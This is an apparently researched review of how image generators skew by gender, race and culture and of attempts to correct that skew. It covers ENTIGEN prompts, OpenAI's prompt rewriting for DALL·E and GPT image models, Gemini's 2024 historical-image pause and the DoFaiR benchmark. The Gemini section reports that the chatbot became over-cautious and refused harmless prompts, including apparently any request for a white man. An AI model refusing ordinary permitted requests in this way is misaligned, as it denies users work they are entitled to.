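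For skin colour, the plain prompts for doctors and police officers scored 1 on every model. Adding "irrespective of their skin color" lowered the scores to 0.71 on minDALL·E, 0.67 on DALL·E-mini and 0.50 on Stable Diffusion. These figures come from at most eighteen pictures per model, so relabelling one picture could move a score by 0.11 or more. On minDALL·E, the unrelated statement about honesty lowered the score further than the skin-colour phrase did, to 0.60. For the wearable items, the skin-colour phrase helped only on DALL·E-mini.

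The results were most consistent for culture. Adding "from diverse cultures" to the wedding prompts cut the score from 0.90 to 0.60 on minDALL·E, from 0.90 to 0.70 on DALL·E-mini and from 0.92 to 0.33 on Stable Diffusion.

Some phrases overcorrected the skew. With the gender sentence added to the prompt, Stable Diffusion generated more women than men as police officers, and DALL·E-mini generated men for a person wearing makeup. The diversity score doesn't show which gender is in the majority, so a swing from mostly men to mostly women can look like no change.

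In a much larger test, the same gender sentence made the imbalance worse on average. *MoESD* covers 153 occupations with 100 pictures each and measures how far the share of men is from half. Adding the sentence raised the average distance from 28.1 to 37.9 percentage points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 32.6 to 37.4 on version 2.1. *MoESD* suggests that its occupations were harder to balance than ENTIGEN's. The measure also doesn't show direction, so some occupations may have changed from mostly men to mostly women, or the reverse. *MoESD* is the better guide to the sentence's effect on Stable Diffusion because ENTIGEN used only nine pictures per occupation.

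### Image quality

Bansal and colleagues also asked the annotators whether each picture showed a recognisable person and matched the prompt. They concluded that the phrases largely preserved quality, with exceptions for professions. The declines for professions were large. On Stable Diffusion, the average number of good pictures out of nine fell from 8.5 to 3 with the gender sentence and to 3.5 with the skin-colour sentence. On DALL·E-mini, it fell from 8.5 to 5.5 and 5, respectively. Stable Diffusion's average for wedding pictures stayed at 8.

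Part of the problem may be that Stable Diffusion often produced pictures of several people when the prompt included "all individuals". Annotators could not assign one gender or skin colour to a group, so these pictures also did not count towards the diversity score. In *MoESD*, the gender sentence left a computed score for visual appeal almost unchanged, at 5.13 on a scale of 1 to 10. That score measures how attractive a picture is, so a picture of a crowd can score well even when the prompt asked for a portrait of a doctor.

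### Understanding the request or reacting to a word

A phrase that asks for diversity might change a model's pictures because the model processes the meaning of the whole sentence, or because it responds to single words such as "gender" or "skin color" regardless of the rest. One test is to add "irrespective of skin color" to a prompt that already produces mostly dark-skinned people. A model that interprets the phrase correctly would then produce more light-skinned people, while one that responds only to the words would probably shift the pictures in the same direction for every prompt. Another test is to add the key words without the sentence around them.

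Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *Diversity is Not a One-Way Street*, gave DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL three prompts that tended to produce light skin (a wealthy person, a lawyer, a person wearing a suit) and three that tended to produce dark skin (a low-income person, a felon, a person wearing a basketball jersey). They made twelve pictures for each version of each prompt and rated the skin tones themselves.

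The ENTIGEN sentence about skin colour made skin darker in the images for the first three prompts, and every lawyer generated by Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL was dark-skinned. It did not make skin lighter for the other three. Midjourney already generated slightly more dark-skinned felons than light-skinned ones, and the sentence increased that skew. Adding only the words "skin color" had much the same effect as the full sentence in every case.

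For skin colour, then, the models seem to react to the words. The likely cause is again that captions seldom mention skin colour when it is the assumed default. When Fraser and colleagues searched LAION for "skin color", they found mostly pictures of darker-skinned people. The study is small, but its result fits a 2026 finding by Nizam and Davis that ENTIGEN left skin tones further from an even mix than plain prompts did. The phrase can therefore do harm by strengthening the stereotype for prompts such as "a felon".

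The culture result may have a similar explanation. Bansal and colleagues searched a public collection of training captions and found that captions containing "culture" also contained "Indian" 394 times, "Chinese" 322 times and "Western" 75 times. The word alone could therefore shift a wedding picture away from the Western default.

The gender results are harder to explain. When Bansal and colleagues deleted "irrespective of their gender" from two prompts, DALL·E-mini went back to drawing police officers as men and people wearing makeup as women. The remaining words, "if all individuals can be a police officer", still express the request, so this result counts against the idea that the model understood it. But the deleted phrase had shifted police officers away from men and makeup wearers towards men, which it could not have done by simply pulling every picture towards one gender.

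The captions did not explain the effect, and Bansal and colleagues offered no other explanation. The exact phrase "irrespective of their gender" appeared only once, and the six pictures whose captions contained both "gender" and "makeup" showed only women. Fraser and colleagues also got less conclusive results for gender, and pointed out that the word "gender" has no strong visual association with men or women. Their LAION search for it mostly returned covers of gender studies textbooks.

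### Word order

If a model responds to the meaning of a prompt, rearranging the words without changing that meaning should make little difference to the pictures. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?*, tested this with attribute modifiers, which are simpler than diversity phrases because they specify exactly who should appear. They placed the modifier before the subject ("Black monk") or after it ("monk who is black"). They generated 50 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion, 52 with Adobe's Firefly, and usually 30 or more with DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT.

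The table gives the percentage of pictures that clearly showed the requested trait, calculated from the raw counts in *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?*.

| Request | Modifier | Stable Diffusion | DALL·E 3 | Firefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black monk | before | 100 | 52 | 65 |
| | after | 0 | 6 | 50 |
| Female Korean soldier | before | 84 | 63 | 100 |
| | after | 0 | 69 | 100 |
| Woman American football player | before | 72 | 100 | 100 |
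| | after | 10 | 100 | 79 |
| Asian US politician | before | 100 | 37 | 94 |
| | after | 98 | 64 | 82 |

Stable Diffusion drew fifty Asian monks for the prompt with "who is black" and fifty Black monks for the other wording. A model that can't reliably connect "who is black" to "monk" is unlikely to follow a longer conditional sentence about all individuals. The words alone don't explain the difference either, because both prompts contain "black" and "monk". Position clearly matters, and Shin and colleagues suggest that a modifier gets more emphasis at the start of a prompt, whereas ENTIGEN's phrases all come at the end.

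Across the whole set, putting the modifier first brought the pictures closer to the request on all three systems, with the largest gain on Stable Diffusion and the smallest on DALL·E 3. ChatGPT expands prompts before DALL·E 3 draws them, which may make the original order less important. The DALL·E 3 results are the least reliable because the researchers asked for grids of pictures to work within ChatGPT's usage limits, and many of the small figures in the grids were too hard to classify.

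### Five newer generators

Newer generators handle long prompts better, so they might also respond better to a request for diversity. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them: DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4, FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs, SDXL Turbo (a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL) and xAI's Grok-2 Image. For a CEO, a nurse, a software engineer, a teacher and an athlete, the paper compared a plain prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", with a longer one that asked for a single person in a realistic style, told the model to avoid stereotypes, and added "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch".

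Each model made ten pictures per prompt, and human annotators labelled them. The table averages the results over the five occupations. The race figures leave out anyone the annotators did not label as Asian, Black or white.

| Model | Women, plain (%) | Women, with instruction (%) | Distance from half women, plain (points) | Distance from half women, with instruction (points) | White people, plain (%) | White people, with instruction (%) |
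|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64 | 72 | 22 | 30 | 4 | 16 |
| Imagen 4 | 58 | 84 | 32 | 38 | 66 | 8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57 | 60 | 31 | 30 | 76 | 42 |
| SDXL Turbo | 40 | 78 | 50 | 36 | 66 | 0 |
| Grok-2 Image | 40 | 82 | 50 | 48 | 68 | 8 |

The instruction changed who appeared far more than it improved the balance. Across all 25 pairs of model and occupation, the gender split was on average 37 points from even, both with the plain prompts and with the instruction.

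Grok-2 Image overcorrected most clearly. Its images of CEOs and software engineers changed from all men to all women, while its nurses and teachers were all women under both prompts. Only one of its ten athletes changed from a man to a woman.

The instruction improved gender balance most in SDXL Turbo, where women rose from none to 60% of CEOs and 30% of software engineers. But the model's athletes went from all men to all women, and its pictures no longer showed any white people. With the instruction, all its nurses, software engineers and athletes were Black, and all its teachers were Asian.

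Imagen 4 was the only model to make a large change to a job it had drawn as entirely female, reducing women from 100% to 40% of nurses. It also made its CEOs less balanced by gender, raising women from half to 90%. All of its CEOs were white before the instruction and none were afterwards.

FLUX.1-dev produced the best single result. Women rose from 0% to 43% of its software engineers, with equal shares of Asian, Black and white people. But women fell from 56% to 33% of its CEOs, and its nurses stayed entirely female and mostly white.

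Raza and colleagues describe DALL·E 3's response as limited. The racial mix of its CEOs improved from 80% Asian to 40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% white. But its CEOs and software engineers became all women, and its software engineers became all Asian.

With only ten pictures per prompt and no significance tests, individual figures could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Even if a generator were equally likely to show women and men, the share of women in a set of ten would differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average. The complete reversals are less likely to be due to chance. The longer prompt also made several changes, so the study can't show which words in the prompt were responsible.

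The wording about a batch may be part of the problem. The sample code that Raza and colleagues published for DALL·E 3 requests one picture at a time, so the model generates each picture without access to the others. If each request produces a person who breaks the stereotype, every picture may show the same kind of person. That would explain the all-female CEOs, though nobody has tested it here.

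A language model can instead write a different addition for each prompt. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, reports that this significantly increased diversity on Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and worked particularly well on the less advanced generators. Tailoring the addition to the prompt may matter, since a fixed fairness instruction in the system prompt slightly increased the skew of two generators that Park and colleagues tested. But with elaborate prompts, Peinl's method sometimes produced pictures that strayed from what users wanted, and it still had trouble representing disability.

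## How DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 added words for gender and ethnicity to users' prompts

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 handled prompts about people so that it would produce diverse images without users asking for them. Users soon concluded that the software was adding words such as "black" or "female" to their prompts. For DALL·E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI openly had ChatGPT rewrite the whole prompt.

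### The July 2022 announcement

OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied the technique at the system level when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI did not say whether the technique changed the prompt, the model or the selection of finished pictures.

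The only published result came from an internal evaluation, in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI didn't give the rate before or after. If the figure is a ratio of percentages, the starting rate was at most 8.3%, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. The figure doesn't show whether most users saw diversity afterwards, since it would fit a rise from 1% to 12% as well as one from 8% to 96%.

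The evaluation also recorded users' impressions, not the number of people from each group. A user who saw one dark-skinned firefighter among nine light-skinned ones could reasonably report diverse backgrounds. OpenAI had named the world's population as its target distribution but published no shares for any group, so nobody could calculate how close the pictures came to it. It also did not report how many users took part, which prompts they saw, or whether the pictures still matched the prompts as well as before.

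### The sign test

*A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) dates the change to July 18 and describes an experiment that Twitter user Andy Baio posted the same day. Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". The model produced images of people holding signs with words he had not asked for, such as "woman", "Africa", "black" and "Asian". He concluded that OpenAI's software was adding demographic words to some prompts.

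The test works because the prompt is unfinished. If the software adds "black woman" to the end of "a person holding a sign that says", the generator may write those words on the sign. The same words added to a complete prompt, such as "a photo of a teacher", describe the teacher, so the user sees only a picture of a Black woman teaching.

Other users tried similar prompts. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* (2022) reproduced pictures generated from "a person holding a sign that says" and from pixel-art versions of that prompt, and reported that words for race or gender occasionally appeared.

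Hidden additions are the most natural explanation for these signs, but photographs of protests also contain signs with words such as "women". A better test would have compared pictures from the same prompt before and after July 18, but neither account reports such a comparison. The signs also can't be used to measure how often the software added words, because DALL·E 2 often jumbled the letters of words in its pictures.

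OpenAI had therefore confirmed that it was treating underspecified prompts about people differently. Users came up with the idea that it did so by adding words at random, and they also compiled the list of words. The Daily Beast reported later in 2022 that OpenAI still had not explained exactly what it had done.

According to The Daily Beast, DALL·E 2 drew almost exclusively white men for "CEO" before the update and a much more varied group afterwards. However, Luccioni and colleagues, who used OpenAI's API, found DALL·E 2 more skewed than Stable Diffusion. The technique may not have covered the API, or its effect there may have been too small to offset the model's defaults.

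Critics disagreed about whether it matters that the model itself stayed the same. Offert and Phan argue that OpenAI corrected the user instead of the model, and that this concealed the dominance of whiteness in the model's visual culture without confronting it. Casey Fiesler, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, also called the technique a "band-aid" in an interview with The Daily Beast, but she preferred it to more pictures of white men because people see only the output, and that is what affects them.

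### Complaints about accuracy and consent

Some users objected to any change they had not approved. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *DALLE - OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse*, the first poster argued that people choose words carefully to get a precise result and that hidden additions would interfere. The poster expected more trouble once developers could build products on DALL·E, and wanted OpenAI to improve the training data instead.

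The thread's main example was a set of pictures made from the prompt "Mario as a real Italian man", in which the man's ethnicity didn't seem to match the prompt. OpenAI had said that it used the technique only when a prompt left out race or gender. But "Italian" is a nationality, so software that looked for words such as "white" or "Asian" may have treated the man's race as unspecified. This is a guess, and one set of pictures can't show how common the problem was.

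Another participant, who used DALL·E to draw storyboards, had noticed that characters' ethnicity varied at random, although a storyboard character normally has to look the same from one picture to the next. This participant was less critical of the change itself, reasoning that DALL·E had previously drawn white women for "beautiful women" but could already draw Black people on request, so the new behaviour might mean "no default ethnicity". The participant still thought that OpenAI should have asked for consent.

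### ChatGPT as the prompt writer

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI described how it rewrote prompts. The user typed a request into ChatGPT, and GPT-4, the language model behind it, wrote the prompt for the image generator. If the request was vague, GPT-4 added details to make the picture more compelling. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the system's risks and safeguards, explains how the company used this step to change who appeared in the images.

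OpenAI had first given an early version to a small group of trial users. The people in their pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI described the same skew as the model's default behaviour, along with a general tendency towards a Western point of view. The trial pictures alone wouldn't establish that default, because the users may have asked for many young women.

In response, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's system prompt so that ChatGPT would give more diverse descriptions of people. If a prompt already described its people, ChatGPT was supposed to leave those details unchanged. OpenAI calls adding specific details "grounding". For example, ChatGPT turned the request "A portrait of a veterinarian" into several more detailed scenes. The card shows pictures from before and after the tuning.

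OpenAI also relaxed the broad filters on its training data and relied more on narrow ones for particular kinds of harmful image. It did this partly to correct the loss of pictures of women that filtering had caused for DALL·E 2. The card gives no separate measurement of the effect.

Choosing which attributes to add raises the question of what demographic mix the images should show. In 2022 OpenAI referred to the world's population. In the DALL·E 3 system card, it acknowledged that its choices might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region", and it did not specify what share each group should have.

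### How well the rewriting worked

OpenAI tested six configurations, combining two system prompts for ChatGPT, the original and the tuned one, with three ways of handling the prompt that ChatGPT rewrote. The rewritten prompt either went straight to DALL·E 3 or was first rewritten again by GPT-4 or by a version of the smaller GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained further for the task.

| Second rewriting model | Original system prompt | Tuned system prompt |
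|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5 with further training | 71.1 | 77.1 |

Tuning the system prompt alone raised the score by 3.2 points. Adding either version of a second rewriting model raised it by at least 10 points, with both the original and the tuned system prompt.

OpenAI nevertheless launched DALL·E 3 with the configuration that scored 64.0, citing a trade-off between waiting time, performance and user experience. A second language model would have added a step to every request. The launch version's score was about a fifth of the way from the lowest score in the table to the highest.

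The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's idea of correct behaviour, and OpenAI warns that they are meaningful only relative to each other. A score of 64.0 does not mean that 64% of the pictures were balanced, and the table does not show how much any configuration reduced demographic skew. OpenAI did not list the tasks, say how it weighted them or give the number of prompts.

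The description of the tests in the DALL·E 3 system card suggests that they were run on the rewritten prompts. One test checked whether ChatGPT added gender and race where it should, and another measured the mix of attributes it added. An image generator can leave out a requested attribute or apply it to the wrong person, so a prompt that scores well may still not produce the intended picture.

### Effects on other people, places and potatoes

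OpenAI published several examples of rewritten prompts that changed more of the image than they should have. One described a woman playing the violin in a dimly lit concert venue, next to a man playing the guitar. OpenAI made one set of pictures with the man described as "Asian" and another with "African". The prompt didn't specify the woman's ethnicity, but she tended to look Asian when the man was described as Asian. The word "African" did not affect her appearance in the same way.

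This is attribute leakage, and it would work against a request for a mixed group. If a language model describes one of two musicians as Asian and does not specify the other's ethnicity, the image may show two Asian musicians. Describing the violinist too might prevent that, but it would add more details the user had not requested. OpenAI did not explain why only one of the two words spread, and its sample pictures are too few to show how often this happens.

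Another example prompt described an elderly gentleman with tan skin and mid-century clothes reading a newspaper in a park. OpenAI changed the prompt only by adding "Japanese" before "gentleman". The man's ethnicity changed, as intended, but so did the blurred scene behind him. OpenAI attributed the new background to the added word, but some of the difference could have come from the random starting noise. In the card, OpenAI compared only one picture from each prompt and didn't say whether both began from the same noise. If the effect is real, a user who wanted a park in Lisbon could get scenery from another country without having mentioned that country.

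One example involved two versions of a prompt about a kingdom of potatoes. One described tiny potato kings on thrones, looking out over potato farms and villages. In the other, ChatGPT had placed a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles and straight blonde hair among the potato citizens. The instruction to describe people had taken effect in a scene that didn't need any. OpenAI calls this over-grounding and says it was a particular difficulty in early versions.

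Similar wording appeared after launch. *For Dalle-3 API users. Automatic prompt modification is a deep rabbit hole!*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, reports that the prompt "images of ducks" was rewritten as a long description of a lake with "a diverse group of ducks". The duck prompt may not have triggered a demographic instruction, because language models also use "diverse" to mean "assorted". The developer who wrote the post also submitted "images of toys" three times, and one of the three rewritten prompts mentioned "diverse toys".

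OpenAI also used the rewriting step to remove the names of public figures, which could change how a person was described. In one test, the name Nelson Mandela became "a well-respected elderly black politician". Here the rewriting added a word for race to replace the name, not to make the people shown more varied.

### When ChatGPT left the default alone

OpenAI knew that the tuned system prompt did not work on every request. For example, it noted that a request for two people with signs saying "we the people" who worked at "The Bank of the People" could bypass what it called "diversity enrichment".

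Plainer requests could do so too. Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024 for *Rendering misrepresentation*, a Brookings Institution commentary, and examined both the rewritten prompts and the images.

| Request | Diversity wording in the rewritten prompt | People in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "a group of rich people" | "A diverse group" in the published example | Some diversity in slightly under half of 20 pictures, with few people of Asian ancestry |
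| "rich people" | None | A general lack of diversity in 10 pictures |
| "a successful person" | None, and no gender, ethnicity or age | A young white man in each of 20 pictures |

Baum and Villasenor suggest that "a group of" triggered the diversity wording. Their comparison supports this but doesn't establish it, since they varied the phrase for only one subject. "A diverse group of people" is also a common expression that a language model might write without being instructed to. It refers to diversity only in general terms, whereas the system card had described ChatGPT giving people specific attributes.

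When the prompt was "a successful person", all twenty rewritten prompts left the person's gender and ethnicity open. The published one added a tailored suit, a luxury watch and an office with a view of the city skyline, but referred to the person as "they". DALL·E 3 drew a white man every time. This gives some support to Fiesler's description of the 2022 technique as a band-aid, because the model returned to its default when ChatGPT didn't specify gender or ethnicity.

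When Baum and Villasenor themselves added "diverse and representative" to prompts, the people in the images became more varied. They argue, however, that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show the mix of people typical of each city rather than maximum diversity. A fixed instruction to add diversity would make both scenes inaccurate, a problem Google had found with Gemini's historical pictures two months earlier.

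### The figures OpenAI published in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced 4o image generation. Earlier versions of ChatGPT had sent a written prompt to a separate image generator, but the new generator was part of GPT-4o, the language model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compared the new generator with DALL·E 3 on underspecified prompts for one person, such as "a doctor", and for several people, such as "three construction workers". It reported each demographic group's share of the people in the pictures.

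| Result (%) | DALL·E 3, one person | 4o, one person | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14 | 21 | 35 | 44 |
| White people | 90 | 67 | 81 | 64 |
| Black people | 0 | 19 | 3 | 21 |
| East Asian people | 7 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| People with light skin | 90 | 59 | 88 | 62 |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35 | 46 | 95 | 100 |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52 | 85 | 80 | 100 |

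The new model produced a better mix on most measures, with the largest gains for race and skin tone. Black people accounted for most of the increase, while the share of East Asian people fell. In pictures of one person, the East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian categories together made up only 4%. Asia has more than half the world's population, so these pictures were still far from the target OpenAI had named in 2022. By 2025, OpenAI no longer claimed that target and wrote that no single balance was correct.

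Gender improved much less. For 54% of the prompts about one person, all twenty pictures from the new model showed the same gender. OpenAI also calculated Shannon entropy, which for two genders is

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of women. The result is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 if the split is even. A single collection with 21% women would score 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27, which corresponds to about 5% of one gender and 95% of the other. It probably calculated the entropy for each prompt separately and then took the average. If so, a typical prompt produced almost all men or almost all women, and much of the overall mix came from prompts with opposite defaults.

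Groups looked far more balanced, but a picture of three construction workers has three chances to include a woman, so even a skewed model is more likely to show both genders somewhere in twenty pictures of groups than in twenty pictures of individuals. The figures for groups are also weak evidence of who appears when a user asks for a single doctor.

Measurements of DALL·E 3 conflict. OpenAI said in 2023 that the model tended to show women, but in 2025 it reported 86% men in pictures of one person. Raza and colleagues found mostly women and very few white people in the model's pictures of five occupations. Different prompts explain some of the conflict. Whether the pictures came from ChatGPT or the API may also matter, because OpenAI noted that the two sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results. OpenAI's 2025 figures are closest to the result from Baum and Villasenor,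 who got twenty successful white men.

OpenAI also tested whether the models added diversity where it didn't belong, using prompts such as "The founding fathers" that should give a predictable result. The pictures had the expected attributes 92% of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97% for the new model. So the new model produced more varied pictures for open prompts without making more of these errors.

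The addendum does not show how much of the improvement, if any, came from wording added to prompts. OpenAI planned to use more varied examples in the later stages of training, which would change the model itself. It also hoped to eventually adapt the default mix to each user's location. In the meantime, users could state the attributes they wanted or change their personalization settings.

### The 2026 models

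OpenAI has since published less about representation. Neither its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, evaluates which people the model draws when a prompt is underspecified. Both concentrate on blocking harmful pictures, such as sexual or violent ones, and on preventing the model from helping people make biological weapons. The cards therefore don't show whether the progress that OpenAI reported in 2025 has continued or reversed.

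Outside evidence suggests that the old defaults persist. Dai and colleagues got a white bride and groom from GPT Image 2. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) describes an April 2026 test of ChatGPT that used a new account, no personalization and a separate chat for each request. A plain request for each of eleven occupations produced seven men and four women. Nine of the eleven looked white, and the other two were an Asian line cook and a Latino janitor.

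The author then repeated the requests, adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Almost all the pictures now showed women, and nine of the eleven people had short dark hair. The author also judged nine of the eleven to be racially ambiguous. ChatGPT seemed to have replaced one default with another, much as Grok-2 Image did when Raza and colleagues asked it for diversity. The test used one picture per occupation and instruction, so it can illustrate that pattern but can't measure it.

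### Seeing and avoiding prompt revision

DALL·E 2's users had to guess the hidden words from signs in the generated images, but DALL·E 3's API returned the rewritten prompt to developers in a field called "revised_prompt". Revision was on by default, and *For Dalle-3 API users. Automatic prompt modification is a deep rabbit hole!* describes no setting to disable it. Developers could only ask the system, within the prompt, to leave the prompt unchanged, as OpenAI's documentation advised. Nobody can now repeat the tests of either model through the API, because OpenAI retired both on May 12, 2026, according to *Images*, OpenAI's API reference.

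For the current models, prompt revision depends on how a developer sends the request. Requests through the Responses API go to a language model, which determines when to make a picture. OpenAI states in its documentation that this language model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance". The developer can read the revised prompt in the "revised_prompt" field, but none of the documented options, such as size, quality and file format, turns revision off.

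The other route, the Image API, lets the developer choose the image model directly, as OpenAI's *Image generation* guide explains. This avoids the separate language model, but OpenAI says its GPT image models do not return a revised prompt through this API.

Even when a developer sends the prompt directly, OpenAI's newest image models may plan a picture before rendering it. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes a "complexity" setting that controls the amount of planning and can be low, medium or high (the default). The guide recommends high for prompts that leave design decisions open, such as the layout of a football celebration. It doesn't specify whether the planning also covers the gender or ethnicity of people the prompt leaves undescribed. A developer who sends "a doctor" this way can reduce the planning, but gets no revised prompt that would show whether the plan specified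 a man.

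## Gemini's historical images and the cost of diversity instructions in accuracy

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature. Gemini had been varying people's ethnicity even in historical scenes where doing so was inaccurate. Researchers have since measured how often an instruction to diversify a picture makes it historically wrong. The episode also helped shape US rules on which AI systems the government may buy.

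### The launch, the complaints and the pause

Google's Gemini, formerly Bard, gained image generation at the start of February, using the company's text-to-image model Imagen 2. Users on X soon shared pictures of historical figures with implausible ethnicities. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, requests for America's founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers in 1943 had produced almost no white people. Such posts show that the errors happened but not how often, because people tend to share surprising results.

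Users also complained that Gemini refused some requests. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* that Gemini seemed to reject every request for a picture of a white man.

On February 21 Google apologised for "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions", as The Verge reported in *Google apologizes for "missing the mark" after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024). The next day it paused the generation of all pictures of people. On February 23 Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

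Raghavan wrote that because Google's users live all over the world, someone who asks for football players probably wants to see more than one ethnicity. But he said a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what the request describes. According to him, Google's tuning for variety had ignored cases that "should clearly not show a range", and the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

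Google was not the only company with the problem. Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's Imagine AI also drew racially diverse founding fathers.

### What Google did not disclose

The Associated Press called Raghavan's post a "partial explanation" in *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*. Raghavan did not specify whether "tuning" meant further training of the image model, further training of the chatbot, a system prompt, or software that adds words to the user's request.

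Outside evidence suggests that Gemini revised users' prompts. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* cites a user named Gostev, who observed that Gemini's modified prompts explicitly mentioned different ethnicities. A press report in the AI Incident Database says more cautiously that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary". Platformer treated the rewriting as established. These accounts make it likely that a language model added attribute modifiers before Imagen 2 generated the image, but they don't show what instruction the language model followed.

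OpenAI had described its rewriting rules for DALL·E 3, but in its post Google did not give the wording of any instruction, the requests that triggered it, a target share for any group or the number of pictures affected. It also didn't explain why caution had grown "over time", or whether that happened before or after the launch.

The cause of the refusals is also in dispute. Platformer attributed them to the prompt rewriting, whereas Raghavan said Gemini had separately become too cautious. If Raghavan is right, training Gemini to be historically accurate would have corrected its images of German soldiers but not stopped the refusals.

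### How the feature returned

In August 2024 Google began letting paying subscribers generate pictures of people with its newer Imagen 3 model, starting in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The new version did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children.

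Free users had Imagen 3 by October but still could not generate images of people, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). In early 2025, Li found the feature working on some free accounts (*Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*). The pause therefore lasted about six months for some subscribers and a year for many other users. Google's August announcement did not explain how the new version recognised settings that call for a particular kind of person.

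### When context settles who belongs in the picture

The historical errors are what one would expect from a rule that varies ethnicity whenever the prompt names none. OpenAI had announced much the same condition for DALL·E 2 in 2022. Such a rule can produce errors because a place, date or event in the prompt can determine which ethnicities are accurate without mentioning ethnicity.

| Prompt | What the context settles | Effect of varying ethnicity |
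|---|---|---|
| A doctor | Almost nothing | Reasonable |
| A German soldier in 1943 | Nearly everything | Wrong in almost every picture |
| A medieval English king in a modern stage production | The role, but not the actor | Reasonable |

For the doctor, the rule works. Someone still has to choose a target distribution, but no choice of ethnicity contradicts the prompt.

In the prompt for a German soldier, the country and year already indicate his likely ethnicity. The German army raised small units of Indian and Arab volunteers, so the correct share of such men is slightly above zero. A generator that gives every ethnicity an equal chance will get the soldier's ethnicity wrong nearly every time. A user who wants to see the Indian or Arab volunteers can name their unit.

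An exception for historical prompts would also fail, as the stage production shows. The prompt contains "medieval", "English" and "king", so a keyword filter could easily treat it as historical and have the model draw a white man. But the person in the picture is a living actor, and a modern theatre can cast a Black man or an Asian woman as the king. The software has to identify both who is pictured and when the story is set.

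A target distribution therefore has to depend on the whole prompt. According to Maginative, Adobe adjusts pictures to show ethnicities common in the user's region. That could suit a request for a doctor, but if a user in Nigeria asks for a German soldier in 1943, the picture should reflect the German army of that time rather than Nigeria's population.

Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work. He thought Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to solve it properly in the time they had.

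### Measuring the cost with DoFaiR

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how much diversity phrases in prompts reduce the accuracy of images. They could not test Gemini because of Google's pause, so they used DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0.

The DoFaiR benchmark has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each pairs a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. The language model GPT-4o proposed events from 1700 to 2024 across six world regions. Software then searched Wikipedia for passages about the participants, and GPT-4o used these to label the largest racial or gender group and every group involved. Two student volunteers checked 130 entries and found 92.5% of the race labels and 94.2% of the gender labels correct.

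Wan and colleagues first used a plain prompt for the faces of representative people from the group in question. They then added a diversity phrase, either "from diverse racial groups", adapted from Bianchi and colleagues, or the "irrespective" sentence from ENTIGEN. Both phrases had versions for gender. The FairFace classifier labelled every face it found with one of seven races and one of two genders.

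Two of the measures capture the trade-off:

group accuracy = (groups correctly present + groups correctly absent) ÷ all possible groups

excess diversity = (groups in the picture − groups in the historical record) ÷ all possible groups

Suppose the record lists only white people among the founding fathers, and a picture shows white, Black and East Asian men. Of the seven groups, one is correctly present and four are correctly absent, so group accuracy is 5 ÷ 7, or 71%. The other two are wrongly present, so excess diversity is 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. Neither measure depends on how many people from each group appear, so a picture of fifty delegates gets the same scores whether one or twenty-five of them are Black.

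The table gives the results for DALL·E 3 with the ENTIGEN sentence. The last three rows are attempts to repair the damage.

| Prompt | Race: group accuracy (%) | Race: excess diversity (%) | Gender: group accuracy (%) | Gender: excess diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.90 | 18.98 | 78.36 | 5.22 |
| With the ENTIGEN sentence | 56.39 | 31.01 | 69.72 | 21.13 |
| Same, plus "Think step by step" | 62.92 | 23.51 | 71.83 | 22.62 |
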